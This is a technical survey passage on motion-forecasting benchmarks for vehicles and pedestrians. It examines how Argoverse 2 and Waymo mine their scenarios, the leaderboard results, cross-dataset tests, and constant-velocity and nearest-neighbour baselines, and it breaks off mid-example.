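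The benchmark tracks are cleaner than those a vehicle produces as it drives. Waymo produced its tracks with an offline system that has far more computing power than a car and uses the whole recording, including what happened after each moment. Ettinger and colleagues chose this system so that researchers could study behaviour without interference from sensor noise. Argoverse 2 requires the main agent in each scenario to be visible for all 11 seconds, so a cyclist who has just come out from behind a van cannot be the main agent. *Recover to Predict* shows that this exclusion matters, because the error of DeMo, a leading model on Argoverse 2, rises markedly as the number of observed positions falls.

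### How Argoverse 2 picks its agents

Most driving is uneventful, so a random sample would contain few turns, merges or near misses. Argoverse 2 and Waymo therefore *mine* large collections of recorded driving, meaning they search for unusual moments and keep those.

Wilson and colleagues began with recordings from a fleet of self-driving test cars that already carried tags for interesting or hard-to-predict events. They cut each one to 30 seconds. A program then gave every track in the recording a score for "interestingness", made up of five parts:

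- **Object category:** whether the agent belongs to one of the rarer types.
- **Kinematics:** sharp turns and strong acceleration or braking.
- **Map complexity:** paths through intersections, lane changes and complicated stretches of road.
- **Social context:** movement through areas dense with other agents, with a bonus for types other than cars.
- **Relation to the ego vehicle:** paths that cross the route the ego vehicle intends to take.

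Next, they cut the recordings into 11-second windows in which at least one candidate was visible throughout. The candidate with the highest score became the *focal agent*, the one evaluated in the single-agent benchmark. Every other agent that was visible throughout and within 30 metres of the ego vehicle became a *scored actor*. The multi-agent benchmark evaluates both the focal agent and the scored actors.

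The social part of the score measures crowding, so a high score does not show that road users interacted. A car in dense but smoothly flowing traffic gets a high score even if nobody changes speed because of it.

To check that higher-scoring scenarios are harder to predict, Wilson and colleagues ran WIMP, a 2020 neural network that uses both the map and neighbouring agents, on the test scenarios. Its miss rate rose with the total score. They did not separate the five parts of the score in this check, so it is unclear whether crowded scenes are harder in themselves or whether sharp turns account for the whole rise.

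### How Waymo picks interacting pairs

Ettinger and colleagues chose Waymo's scenes by searching for pairs of agents in a body of driving data orders of magnitude larger than the dataset they released. They wrote simple true-or-false conditions by hand, such as "agent A changed lanes at time t" or "A and B crossed paths with a certain time gap and a certain difference in heading". They then combined these into database queries for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns (where the driver must give way to oncoming traffic), left and right turns at intersections, encounters between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists, close passes and strong acceleration.

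Each match yields a 20-second clip with the interaction near its midpoint and labels on the two agents involved. Waymo cuts the clips into 9.1-second scenes. In the standard validation and test sets, models forecast up to eight agents, selected with a preference for those that do not move straight or at constant speed. In the interactive sets, models forecast only the two labelled agents. In the interactive validation set, 77.5% of pairs are two vehicles, 14.9% are a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% are a vehicle and a cyclist.

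These conditions describe two agents' paths, not whether one agent influenced the other. A car that crosses behind another a few seconds later might have done the same on an empty road. The queries probably find many more pairs that influence each other than a random draw would, but an "interacting" label doesn't prove that any one pair did. The labels also identify which two of perhaps 60 agents a model should consider together, whereas an ego vehicle in traffic has to work that out itself.

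### What mining does to an average

Both searches use the whole recording, including the part that the model must forecast. They pick a car because it is about to brake or turn, even if its history gives no sign of it. This can greatly affect the average error.

Suppose that out of 1,000 cars approaching a crossing, 950 carry on steadily and 50 brake hard, and that their histories look alike. A mined dataset keeps all 50 that brake and a tenth of the others, 145 cars in total. Model A has an average error of 0.5 metres on steady cars and 4 metres on braking ones. Model B's average errors are 0.3 and 5 metres.

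| | All 1,000 cars | The 145 mined cars |
|---|---|---|
| Share that brake | 5% | 34% |
| Average error, model A | 0.68 m | 1.71 m |
| Average error, model B | 0.54 m | 1.92 m |

Model B is better in ordinary traffic, but model A is better on the benchmark. Calculating either average from the other requires knowing how often each kind of scene occurs on the road and how often the search kept it.

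Mining also biases a model's probabilities. A model trained on the mined cars will learn that about a third of such cars brake, when the true figure is one in twenty. If a planner uses these probabilities uncorrected, the ego vehicle will slow down for many events that never happen. Developers can correct the bias with a sample of ordinary driving, but this won't improve their benchmark scores, since the test set has the same bias as the training set.

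Wilson and colleagues chose the bias deliberately, to reward methods that stay safe in rare events over methods that do well on "easy miles". They also observed that errors on Argoverse 1 had barely improved since early 2020. They point out that the constant-velocity model does poorly on Argoverse 2 because of this bias.

Even a mined set consists largely of fairly simple motion. Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026), in *MoCAR*, counted the cases in Argoverse 2's validation set where the agent's heading changes by at least 45 degrees, and found 3,007, about 12% of the total. They compared three models on these cases and on the rest:

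| Model | minFDE, turns of 45° or more | minFDE, all other cases | minFDE overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 2.37 m | 1.10 m | 1.25 m |
| DONUT | 2.01 m | 1.07 m | 1.18 m |
| MoCAR | 1.99 m | 1.07 m | 1.17 m |

QCNet trails DONUT by 7 centimetres overall, but by 36 centimetres on sharp turns and 3 on everything else. Sharp turns make up an eighth of the cases and account for roughly three fifths of the overall gap. A few centimetres on a leaderboard can therefore reflect a substantial difference in one kind of manoeuvre, and the average does not show which.

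### Where the leaderboards stand

ETH/UCY has no official leaderboard. Each paper compiles its own table, usually copying earlier results from the papers that first reported them, so differences in data preparation carry over from one table to the next. Rankings based on differences of a centimetre or two in minADE are therefore uninformative. Comparisons are more reliable when one team reruns several models on identical data, as Weng and colleagues did.

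Argoverse 2 ranks entries by Brier-minFDE. Its most recent listed competitions ran in spring 2025 and closed on 8 June (Argoverse, 2025). Xu and colleagues (2026) compare the test-set results of single models, and DONUT leads with 1.79, ahead of MoCAR at 1.83. *IMR* (Wang, Pan and Liu, 2026) also includes *ensembles*, which merge the forecasts of several separately trained models. Its ensemble of ten models ties with LOF at 1.63.

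| Entry on the single-agent benchmark | Brier-minFDE | minFDE | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANet (leader in December 2022) | 1.92 | 1.36 m | 0.56 |
| DeMo, single model | 1.84 | 1.17 m | 0.67 |
| MoCAR, single model | 1.83 | 1.17 m | 0.66 |
| DONUT, single model | 1.79 | 1.16 m | 0.63 |
| LOF | 1.63 | 1.07 m | 0.56 |
| IMR, ten models | 1.63 | 1.08 m | 0.55 |

Since 2022 the leading minFDE on this benchmark has fallen by about a fifth, while the confidence penalty has hardly changed. Progress has come from placing the six candidate paths better and much less from estimating how likely each one is. Giving all six equal probabilities would produce a penalty of 0.69, and DeMo's probabilities do only slightly better.

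Ensembles also account for part of the progress. DeMo scores 1.84 among single models and 1.73 in the IMR comparison, which allows ensembles. Merging ten models into six final forecasts takes much more computation than running one, and the IMR paper says its decoder is too slow for easy use in real time even without an ensemble.

On the multi-agent benchmark, IMR leads with an average Brier-minFDE of 1.59, against 1.65 for QCNeXt (2023). IMR is ahead because it assigns better confidences to its joint forecasts. QCNeXt still places several agents most accurately in one candidate future, with a joint minFDE of 1.02 metres against IMR's 1.08, and it has a lower miss rate, at 13% against 15%.

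Waymo's 2025 challenges closed on 22 May, and Waymo (2025) promised to keep the leaderboards open afterwards. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is holding no formal challenges in 2026 but still accepts entries. The hidden test set and a limit of three submissions every 30 days make it hard to tune a model to the test answers.

The winner of the 2025 interaction challenge was Parallel ModeSeq, which Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel ModeSeq*, describe as a single model that directly outputs six joint futures for the pair. Many rivals forecast each agent separately and combine the results. Sun, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, took second place. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), a longer paper on the winning method, gives a snapshot of eleven entries in which Parallel ModeSeq is still first:

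| Entry | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Joint minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel ModeSeq | 0.298 | 1.69 m | 38% |
| IMPACT | 0.272 | 2.27 m | 43% |
| TrajFlow | 0.259 | 2.15 m | 42% |
| BeTop (ensemble) | 0.257 | 2.28 m | 44% |
| RetroMotion | 0.256 | 2.09 m | 43% |
| Waymo's own simple baseline | 0.069 | 5.03 m | 78% |

Parallel ModeSeq ranks first on every score, which is unusual because the scores often disagree. For example, "qcnet R braids" has the third-lowest minFDE of the eleven entries in the snapshot but only the ninth-highest soft mAP. Parallel ModeSeq still misses in 38% of cases.

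Its results vary widely by type of road user. Soft mAP is 0.411 for pairs of vehicles, 0.306 for pairs that include a pedestrian and 0.177 for pairs that include a cyclist. The official score of 0.298 is the plain mean of the three, but it would be about 0.38 if each kind of pair were weighted by how common it is in the validation set. Pairs with a cyclist make up less than a tenth of the total but a third of the official score, so a team can raise its score considerably by improving on those pairs alone. Giving cyclists this much weight may be sensible for safety, but it is another way in which the official score differs from typical performance.

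### Testing on a dataset the model has not seen

A model can score well by learning features peculiar to one dataset, such as its cities, its tracking errors or its choice of agents. The direct test for this is to train on one dataset and evaluate on another. Wilson and colleagues did this with the WIMP model. They included only cars, buses and motorcyclists and allowed six candidate paths per case.

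| Trained on | Tested on | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 1, 3 s | 1.14 m | 12% |
| Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 1, 3 s | 2.05 m | 27% |
| Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 2, 3 s | 1.88 m | 26% |
| Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 2, 6 s | 6.82 m | 77% |
| Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2, 6 s | 2.91 m | 43% |

On the Argoverse 1 test, training on Argoverse 2 instead raised the error by 80%. The error rose more on the six-second test, from 2.91 to 6.82 metres, but a model trained only on three-second forecasts could hardly do well at six. The third row avoids that problem by keeping the horizon at three seconds. The error is still 65% higher than on Argoverse 1, partly because Argoverse 2 differs from the training data and partly because it is harder.

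Recent models also lose accuracy when tested on a different dataset. Xu and colleagues tested four models trained on Argoverse 2 on the Argoverse 1 validation set, with no further training. The forecast horizon in Argoverse 1 is half as long, so errors should be lower.

| Model | minFDE on Argoverse 2 (6 s) | minFDE on Argoverse 1 (3 s), no retraining |
|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 1.29 m | 1.55 m |
| DeMo | 1.17 m | 2.03 m |
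| DONUT | 1.16 m | 1.58 m |
| MoCAR | 1.17 m | 1.24 m |

All four errors rose. Even MoCAR's 1.24 metres is slightly worse than the 1.14 metres that WIMP achieved in 2020 after training on Argoverse 1, although WIMP's figure comes from the test set. The ranking also changed. DeMo, DONUT and MoCAR are within a centimetre of one another on Argoverse 2, but on Argoverse 1 DeMo is far behind the other two and also behind QCNet, the weakest of the four on Argoverse 2.

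The experiment changes the data format as well as the traffic, so part of the loss may have nothing to do with how people drive. Argoverse 1 supplies two seconds of history, while these models were trained on five. It also lacks recorded speeds and headings, so Xu and colleagues estimated them from smoothed positions. DeMo's sensitivity to short histories could explain much of its decline. MoCAR was trained on positions with added noise, which would help it cope with rougher data.

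It is a mild test of the latter, because Argo AI built both datasets and both include Miami and Pittsburgh. Moving from US cities to Singapore, or from Argoverse's car-recorded data to INTERACTION's drone recordings, would be a much larger change.

Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) built UniTraj, a software framework that converts nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo dataset into one format so that the same model can train and test on any of them. They found that models performed significantly worse on datasets they had not trained on. Training on more data from more sources improved performance considerably and produced the best result on nuScenes at the time. Models tested on nuScenes had the most to gain from the added data because nuScenes has only 5.5 hours of recordings.

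## The constant-velocity model

The constant-velocity model takes an agent's latest movement and repeats it until the end of the forecast horizon. It has no trained parameters, so it cannot learn patterns peculiar to one dataset and lose accuracy on the next, as a network can. On recordings of people walking, it has matched or beaten much larger models. It does badly on recordings of cars, though partly because of how researchers have implemented it.

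### The rule and a worked example

The model needs only the last two observed positions, $p_i^{-1}$ and $p_i^{0}$. The difference between them is the last displacement, and the forecast adds it once for every future step:

$$\hat p_i^{\,t} = p_i^{0} + t\,\big(p_i^{0} - p_i^{-1}\big), \qquad t = 1, \dots, F$$

Suppose a woman walks at 1.4 metres per second and the recording gives her position every 0.4 seconds, as in ETH/UCY. Her last displacement is 0.56 metres. After twelve time steps, or 4.8 seconds, the model places her 6.72 metres straight ahead of her last recorded position.

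If a pedestrian turns 20 degrees at once and keeps her pace, she ends up 6.72 metres from her starting point, as the model predicts, but in a different direction. The final error, which is the distance between her predicted and actual endpoints, is $2 \times 6.72 \times \sin 10^\circ$, or about 2.3 metres. If she instead keeps her direction and speeds up by a tenth, the final error is 0.67 metres, and if she stops at once it is 6.72 metres.

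Measurement errors grow in the same way. If the last recorded position is 5 centimetres off, so is the last displacement. The model repeats that displacement twelve times, adding 60 centimetres to the initial 5, so the error shifts the end of the forecast by 65 centimetres. Driving data are more sensitive to this because positions are recorded closer together in time. With ten positions a second and a horizon of six seconds, the same 5 centimetres would grow to about 3 metres.

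### Variants

Averaging the velocity over a longer history reduces the effect of noise. The average displacement per step over the last $w$ steps is $(p_i^{0} - p_i^{-w})/w$. With the full ETH/UCY history of eight positions, $w$ is 7, and the 5-centimetre error grows to only 14 centimetres.

Averaging velocity over the observed history makes the estimate lag behind any real change of speed. For example, a car that waits at a red light for three seconds and then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds reaches 4 metres per second, but its average speed over the five seconds is 0.8. A constant-velocity model that uses this average forecasts 4.8 metres of travel in the next six seconds, while one that uses the latest velocity forecasts 24. If the car keeps accelerating to 12 metres per second and then holds that speed, it travels 56 metres.

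A *Kalman filter* is a compromise between the two. At each step it forecasts the next position from its current estimates of position and velocity, then corrects both estimates by part of the gap between the forecast and the new measurement. Suppose it corrects the position by 60% of the gap and the velocity by 30%. The 5-centimetre error then shifts the estimated position by 3 centimetres, the displacement per step by 1.5 centimetres, and the endpoint by 21 centimetres instead of 65. The estimates also take several steps to catch up with a real change of direction.

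Extrapolating acceleration as well as velocity requires three positions, and the effect of small errors in them grows with the square of the time. In the walking example, a 5-centimetre error in the last position moves the endpoint of a constant-acceleration forecast by about 4.5 metres. *SANDO* (2026) describes a planner for robots among moving obstacles. For this reason, the planner includes acceleration in its filter's estimate of the present but leaves it out when extrapolating.

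Benchmarks that accept $K$ candidates need more than one straight line. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, turned the last displacement by a random angle for each candidate:

$$\hat p_i^{\,k,t} = p_i^{0} + t\,R(\theta_k)\,\big(p_i^{0} - p_i^{-1}\big), \qquad \theta_k \sim \mathcal N\big(0, (25^\circ)^2\big)$$

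Here $R(\theta_k)$ rotates the displacement by the angle $\theta_k$, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. With 20 candidates, there is a 91% chance that at least one lies within 5 degrees of the walker's 20-degree turn. That candidate ends less than 0.6 metres from her, compared with 2.3 metres for the single straight line, although both forecasts use the same information about her. All the candidates keep the same speed, so none helps if she stops.

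### The 2019 comparison on ETH/UCY

Schöller and colleagues compared the constant-velocity rule with simple baselines and four recent networks on the standard ETH/UCY task. RED is a *recurrent network*, which reads the positions one at a time and keeps a running summary of them. SR-LSTM is also recurrent but uses information about neighbouring people too. Social GAN and SoPhie generate varied sample paths. The table gives the average errors over the five scenes and the errors on the Hotel scene alone.

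| Model | Candidates | ADE / FDE, all scenes | ADE / FDE, Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 / 0.83 m | 0.27 / 0.51 m |
| RED | 1 | 0.44 / 0.91 m | 0.47 / 0.94 m |
| SR-LSTM | 1 | 0.45 / 0.94 m | 0.37 / 0.74 m |
| Linear regression | 1 | 0.48 / 0.97 m | 0.39 / 0.81 m |
| Small feed-forward network | 1 | 0.74 / 1.48 m | 1.59 / 3.12 m |
| Constant acceleration | 1 | 0.84 / 2.11 m | 0.95 / 2.41 m |
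| Constant velocity, random turns | best of 20 | 0.28 / 0.56 m | 0.19 / 0.35 m |
| Social GAN | best of 20 | 0.32 / 0.60 m | 0.38 / 0.79 m |
| SoPhie | best of 20 | 0.54 / 1.15 m | 0.76 / 1.67 m |

The constant-velocity rule has the lowest average error in both groups, but its lead comes almost entirely from the Hotel scene. Over the other four scenes, its average error is 0.42 metres and RED's is 0.43, and both have final errors of about 0.90 metres. With the same 20 candidates as the random-turn version of the rule, Social GAN did best in Zara1, Zara2 and Univ, three of the five scenes. Without Hotel, its average error is within a centimetre of the random-turn version's, and its final error is lower, at 0.55 metres against 0.61.

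The comparisons with RED and Social GAN are the most reliable because Schöller and colleagues ran both themselves. They copied the SR-LSTM and SoPhie figures from the original papers, which may have used differently prepared data.

### Why the networks did badly on Hotel

In the Hotel scene most people walk up and down the image, while in the other four scenes most walk across it. A network trained on those four learns that people tend to move sideways, which is wrong for Hotel. Schöller and colleagues call this learned tendency an environmental prior. The networks pick it up from the coordinates alone, without a map or picture of the scene.

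To test the explanation, they trained two more versions of the feed-forward network. For the first, they replaced absolute positions with displacements, so that the network could no longer tie a kind of movement to a particular spot. This cut the average error on Hotel from 1.59 metres to 0.45. For the second, they also turned each training path by a random angle, which removed the preferred direction, and the error fell to 0.30. Over all five scenes, the average error fell from 0.74 metres to 0.44 with the first change and 0.42 with both. RED followed the same pattern, and its error fell to 0.41.

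The constant-velocity model treats every place and direction alike by construction, so it already has what the networks gained from this training. Its average error is only 2 or 3 centimetres lower than that of the improved networks. Schöller and colleagues' main result is therefore mostly evidence of a flaw in how people trained networks on four small scenes, and only weak evidence that a network cannot improve on a straight line.

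### How much of the past matters

The networks received eight past positions, while the constant-velocity model uses only the last two. Schöller and colleagues measured how strongly each past displacement affected a network's forecast by computing the gradient, which is how much the output changes for a small change in the input. The latest displacement accounted for 68% of the total influence in the feed-forward network and 80% in RED. The one before it accounted for 8% in both.

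They then retrained the feed-forward network and RED with shorter histories. With only the latest displacement, the feed-forward network's average error was 0.41 metres, compared with 0.42 with the full history, and RED's was 0.40, compared with 0.41. No length in between did noticeably better or worse, probably because the correlations between displacements at different moments ranged from 0.91 to 1.0, so earlier steps mostly repeat the latest one. Adding the neighbours' past paths did not help either.

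This result holds for people who mostly walk steadily across open ground. A five-second history may be more useful for predicting a driver's path. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, trained a small recurrent network on Argoverse 2 without map or neighbour data. Its average error was 3.62 metres when it was given the last five positions, which span 0.4 seconds, and 3.11 metres when it was given all fifty.

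### The Munich evaluation

By the early 2020s, networks had far lower best-of-20 errors than Social GAN. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (2023), Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp compared these networks when each could give only one forecast, arguing that a vehicle usually plans around a single path per person. They ran five published networks on ETH/UCY, five times per scene, and averaged the results.

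| Model | ADE / FDE, best of 20 | ADE / FDE, one forecast | Median time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | not tested | 0.520 / 1.141 m | 0.15 ms |
| Trajectron++ | 0.271 / 0.494 m | 0.555 / 1.162 m | 131 ms |
| Social-Implicit | 0.332 / 0.674 m | 0.733 / 1.516 m | 1.7 ms |
| Social GAN | 0.477 / 0.962 m | 0.774 / 1.642 m | 4.0 ms |
| AgentFormer | 0.233 / 0.393 m | 0.891 / 1.941 m | 49 ms |
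| Y-Net | 0.399 / 0.589 m | 1.117 / 2.302 m | 82 ms |

When each model was limited to one forecast, none of the networks beat the constant-velocity model overall. AgentFormer fell from first to fourth among the networks. Trajectron++ came closest, but it beat the constant-velocity model only on final error in the ETH scene.

The test puts some networks at a disadvantage because they produce random samples and cannot identify the most likely one, so their single forecast is an arbitrary draw. That is a drawback for a vehicle that needs one path, but it does not show that the network's full set of forecasts contains less information than a straight line. Uhlemann and colleagues also could not reproduce Y-Net's published results. Their best-of-20 column has no constant-velocity entry, so the networks' lead there includes any improvement that random turns alone would have given the constant-velocity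 model.

The same study examined which kinds of movement caused the errors. For people walking steadily, the constant-velocity model and Trajectron++ were the most accurate. When someone stood still, the networks tended to forecast that the person would walk, while the constant-velocity model kept the person in place. Uhlemann and colleagues identify these standing people as the main cause of the differences in error, and attribute the networks' mistake to the small number of such cases in the training data. When someone set off or stopped during the forecast, every model failed, including the constant-velocity model. They suggest a hybrid in which a network learns to detect standing people and transitions between standing and walking, and the constant-velocity model handles the rest.

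They also cut the history without retraining. Trajectron++ had an average error of 0.566 metres with one time step (a position and a velocity) and 0.555 with all eight, but AgentFormer's error rose from 0.891 metres with eight steps to 1.175 with two. A network that has always seen eight real positions receives unfamiliar input when most of them are missing or repeated, so this result is consistent with the retraining experiment by Schöller and colleagues. In *Motion Prediction*, an interview on the website of MIRMI, the university's robotics institute, the Munich team say that the last second matters most when forecasting pedestrians. They also warn that ETH/UCY includes only people on pavements, so their findings may not carry over to streets with traffic.

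### Why the same rule has different scores

The constant-velocity model has an average error of 0.39 metres in the 2019 paper and 0.52 metres in the Munich study, on the same five scenes. The model involves no randomness or training, so the data must differ. Most of the gap comes from the ETH scene, where the error is 0.58 metres in one study and 0.995 metres in the other. The two conventions for the speed of the ETH video should produce a difference of about this size.

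In the other four scenes the Munich errors are 5 to 27% higher. Schöller and colleagues kept people who left the picture early, as long as at least two future positions remained. A forecast over two steps has a much smaller error than one over twelve, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. The baseline is a useful check on the data because if two papers report different constant-velocity errors on the same benchmark, their other numbers are not comparable either.

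### Pedestrian results from 2025

*TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) compared constant-velocity forecasts on ETH/UCY with neural networks as recent as MoFlow (2025). The plain constant-velocity model had average and final errors of 0.52 and 1.15 metres, close to the Munich figures. Adding random turns reduced these to 0.47 and 1.02 metres, while MoFlow had errors of 0.20 and 0.32 metres. Random turns reduced the average error by 10% here but by 28% in the 2019 paper, so this version of the baseline may be weaker than it should be. Even a 28% reduction would leave an average error of about 0.37 metres, nearly twice MoFlow's, so the 2019 result with 20 candidates no longer holds for the best networks.

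Part of the networks' advantage comes from how they spread their guesses. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to write and repeatedly improve short forecasting programs, and the final programs have average errors of 0.35 and 0.70 metres. In the program for the Zara1 scene, ten of the 20 candidates go straight with random variation proportional to the person's speed, five turn randomly, three steer away from neighbours' recent paths, and two slow down sharply. These fixed rules are a third more accurate at the endpoint than random turns alone.

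The networks' lead also shrinks on unfamiliar scenes. Zhao and colleagues took networks trained on ETH/UCY and tested them on the Stanford Drone Dataset. The figures below are for the versions trained without the Zara2 scene, and errors are in pixels.

| Model | ADE, best of 20 | FDE, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 18.82 | 37.95 |
| Constant velocity, random turns | 16.28 | 31.84 |
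| Trajectron++ | 46.78 | 68.59 |
| MoFlow | 17.27 | 27.56 |
| EigenTrajectory | 14.53 | 24.94 |

MoFlow's average error is less than half that of the random-turn baseline on ETH/UCY but 6% higher on the Stanford data, though its final error is lower there. Trajectron++ does far worse than the straight-line rule. Only EigenTrajectory, which represents each path as a mix of a few typical shapes, keeps a clear lead in both average and final error. If the networks were trained on coordinates in metres and then given pixels, the change of unit may have added to their errors, whereas the straight-line rule works in any unit.

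*Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports a similar result from a small robot experiment. The learned model had a lower squared error than the constant-velocity model in eight of ten tests, but in the tenth, in a dense crowd, its error was nearly twice as large. If the two models were equally good, the learned one would win at least eight of ten tests about once in 18 tries, so the evidence for its advantage is moderate.

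### Cars on mined driving data

On driving benchmarks, the rule looks much worse. The first two rows of this table come from the papers that introduced the two Argoverse datasets, by Chang and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues, and the third comes from Gadzhiev and Morochko. Each model makes one forecast, and the recurrent networks take as input only the past positions of the agent they forecast.

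| Dataset and horizon | How the rule estimates velocity | Constant velocity, ADE / FDE | Recurrent network, ADE / FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1, 3 s | average over 2 s | 3.53 / 7.89 m | 2.15 / 4.97 m |
| Argoverse 2 test version, 6 s | not stated | 7.75 / 17.44 m | 3.05 / 8.28 m |
| Argoverse 2, 6 s | last two positions | 4.40 / 11.62 m | 3.11 / 8.25 m |

Wilson and colleagues attribute the baseline's final error of 17.44 metres to their preference for scenes with unusual motion. That is part of the reason, but Gadzhiev and Morochko found that the way the baseline calculates velocity also contributes. Chang and colleagues calculate it as the average over the whole history, and the Argoverse 2 paper probably does the same. When Gadzhiev and Morochko used this method on vehicles in a validation sample, the average error was 8.35 metres, close to the official 7.75. When they calculated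 velocity from the last two positions instead, the average error was 4.65 metres.

The two Argoverse 2 rows are not exactly comparable. Wilson and colleagues used an early version of the dataset and tested only cars, buses and motorcyclists, while Gadzhiev and Morochko included pedestrians and cyclists. Still, the two recurrent networks score almost the same, so the tests are probably of similar difficulty. The constant-velocity model's final error is 2.1 times the network's in Wilson and colleagues' test but 1.4 times in Gadzhiev and Morochko's. More than half of the gap Wilson and colleagues reported therefore seems to come from a weak version of the baseline.

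The constant-acceleration model does worse than constant velocity on the same data, with an average error of 10.24 metres at ten positions a second. Its error falls to 5.98 metres when Gadzhiev and Morochko give it only one position a second, because an error of a few millimetres in a position no longer turns into a large error in acceleration. The same change raises the constant-velocity model's error from 4.40 to 5.09 metres, since in these tracks an up-to-date speed matters more than smoothing out noise.

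The constant-velocity model does even worse on Waymo's data. Ettinger and colleagues used the velocity at the moment of the forecast, so averaging velocities did not cause the errors. On the standard validation scenes, the model's average error over eight seconds was 11.0 metres for vehicles, 4.17 for cyclists and 1.55 for pedestrians. A small recurrent network with no map or information about neighbours had errors of 2.63, 1.86 and 0.73 metres, but it could submit six candidate paths and the constant-velocity model only one. The ratio of more than four to one for vehicles therefore overstates how much better the network models traffic.

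On the interactive scenes, the constant-velocity rule's joint minADE for pairs of vehicles was 10.3 metres and the network's was 4.16. Compared with the standard scenes, these are harder for the network but slightly easier for the rule. This makes sense because Waymo's selection favours agents that change speed or direction for the standard set and pairs that meet for the interactive set. Two cars can affect each other with only small changes of speed, and a lone car can brake hard for a red light. A high constant-velocity error therefore indicates changes in speed or direction, but it is a poor measure of how much interaction a scene contains.

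### Why speed changes do the damage

A car that accelerates or brakes at a steady rate $a$ departs from the constant-velocity forecast by $\tfrac12 a t^2$, which averages about $10.7\,a$ metres over an eight-second horizon. An average error of 11 metres therefore corresponds to steady acceleration or braking of only about 1 metre per second squared. Drivers slowing for a junction often brake at 2 metres per second squared, which puts a car that starts at 50 km/h 36 metres short of the forecast after six seconds, even if it stays in its lane.

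Pedestrians can change their speed within a step, but they move slowly, which limits the forecast error when they stop. In the example's worst case, the walker stops dead and is 6.72 metres from her forecast position after 4.8 seconds.

The arithmetic fits Gadzhiev and Morochko's results on 24,984 test cases, which they sorted by the direction of the true path. They had expected the network to lose its advantage on straight roads, at least when positions arrived only once or twice a second. Instead, its average error was 27 to 30% lower than constant velocity's on straight paths and 21 to 27% lower on turns. They define "straight" only by the change of heading, so the category includes cars that stop at a light or pull away from one. They suggest that the network learned typical patterns of braking and acceleration, but they did not test this.

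For pedestrians in the same dataset, constant velocity was more accurate, with an average error of just under 0.8 metres over six seconds. The network's error was 7.6% higher. For cyclists and motorcyclists, there was no clear difference. The same network predicted paths for all types of road user without the type as an input, and vehicles made up 92% of the test cases, so a network trained only on pedestrians might have done better.

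### When a learned model's lead means something

A fair comparison first requires the model and the baseline to make the same number of guesses. If the model submits 20 candidate paths, the baseline should also submit 20, varying speed as well as direction.

The baseline also has to be well tuned. A researcher can choose how many past steps to average by trying several values on validation data, which takes minutes. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) partly does this by comparing its learned model, Enactor, with three constant-velocity baselines that estimate speed over different past periods and take direction from the lane. The choice of period changed the size of Enactor's lead at longer horizons, but Enactor outperformed all three baselines at 2, 5 and 10 seconds.

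Small leads may be noise, since the same network trained twice gives slightly different results. Gadzhiev and Morochko trained each main network ten times and found that the average error typically varied by 0.4 to 2.3% between runs. Before training, they decided to treat any difference under 5% as negligible. By that standard, the constant-velocity model's 2% lead over Trajectron++ in final error in the Munich test is negligible, and its 6% lead in average error is just above the threshold. The network's 29% advantage over constant velocity on Argoverse 2 is much larger than the variation between runs. It is less impressive in absolute terms, because the network's single forecast ends more than 2 metres from the true position in 81% of cases, compared with 85% for constant velocity.

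A single average can also hide which kinds of motion give one model its lead over another, as the results for sharp turns on Argoverse 2 showed. Researchers who compare a model with the constant-velocity model should therefore report results separately for steady motion, changes of speed and turns.

A learned model can be preferable for reasons other than accuracy. *PRISA* (2026), a system that uses roadside laser scanners to assess the safety of intersections, lists constant-velocity and constant-acceleration errors for reference but chooses its forecaster from three learned models. Its risk measure needs a probability for each possible path, and the constant-velocity model predicts only a single path with no probability attached.

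A model can also beat the constant-velocity model without using interaction. The recurrent networks in the Argoverse table had no information about neighbouring cars or the map, yet their final error was 29 to 53% lower. When Chang and colleagues also gave their network the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind and the number of neighbours, its final error on Argoverse 1 fell from 4.97 to 4.95 metres.

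## The nearest-neighbour baseline

The nearest-neighbour baseline finds recorded cases that began like the current one and copies how they continued. It needs no training, and unlike the constant-velocity model, which uses no recorded traffic, it can forecast a turn or a stop. If its error on a benchmark is low, a model can do well there by reproducing similar recorded motion.

### The algorithm

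1. Shift and rotate every path so that its location and direction no longer matter. Chang and colleagues move the first observed position to the origin and turn the path until the last observed position lies on the positive x-axis. They found that this worked better than leaving the paths in map coordinates.
2. Measure the distance between the agent's history and each history in the training data.
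3. Retrieve the $K$ stored cases with the smallest distances.
4. Copy their continuations, then undo the shift and rotation. The result is $K$ candidate futures on the map.

The usual distance in step 2 is Euclidean. If $q^t$ is the agent's normalised position at step $t$ and $s_j^t$ is that of stored case $j$, then

$$d_j = \sqrt{\sum_{t=-h+1}^{0} \lVert q^t - s_j^t \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a car's last three positions, one second apart, are (100, 50), (100, 58) and (100, 64), in metres, on a map whose second coordinate points north. The car is driving north and slowing down. For this example the present position goes to the origin, a variant that Marchetti, Becattini and colleagues (2020) use in *MANTRA*. With the first coordinate pointing ahead and the second to the left, the history becomes (−14, 0), (−6, 0), (0, 0). The training data hold three cases:

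| Stored case | History | Distance | Position 3 s later | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−15, 0), (−7, 0), (0, 0) | 1.41 m | (12, 0) | braked to a stop |
| B | (−13, 0), (−6, 0), (0, 0) | 1.00 m | (9, −8) | turned right |
| C | (−24, 0), (−12, 0), (0, 0) | 11.66 m | (36, 0) | kept a steady speed |

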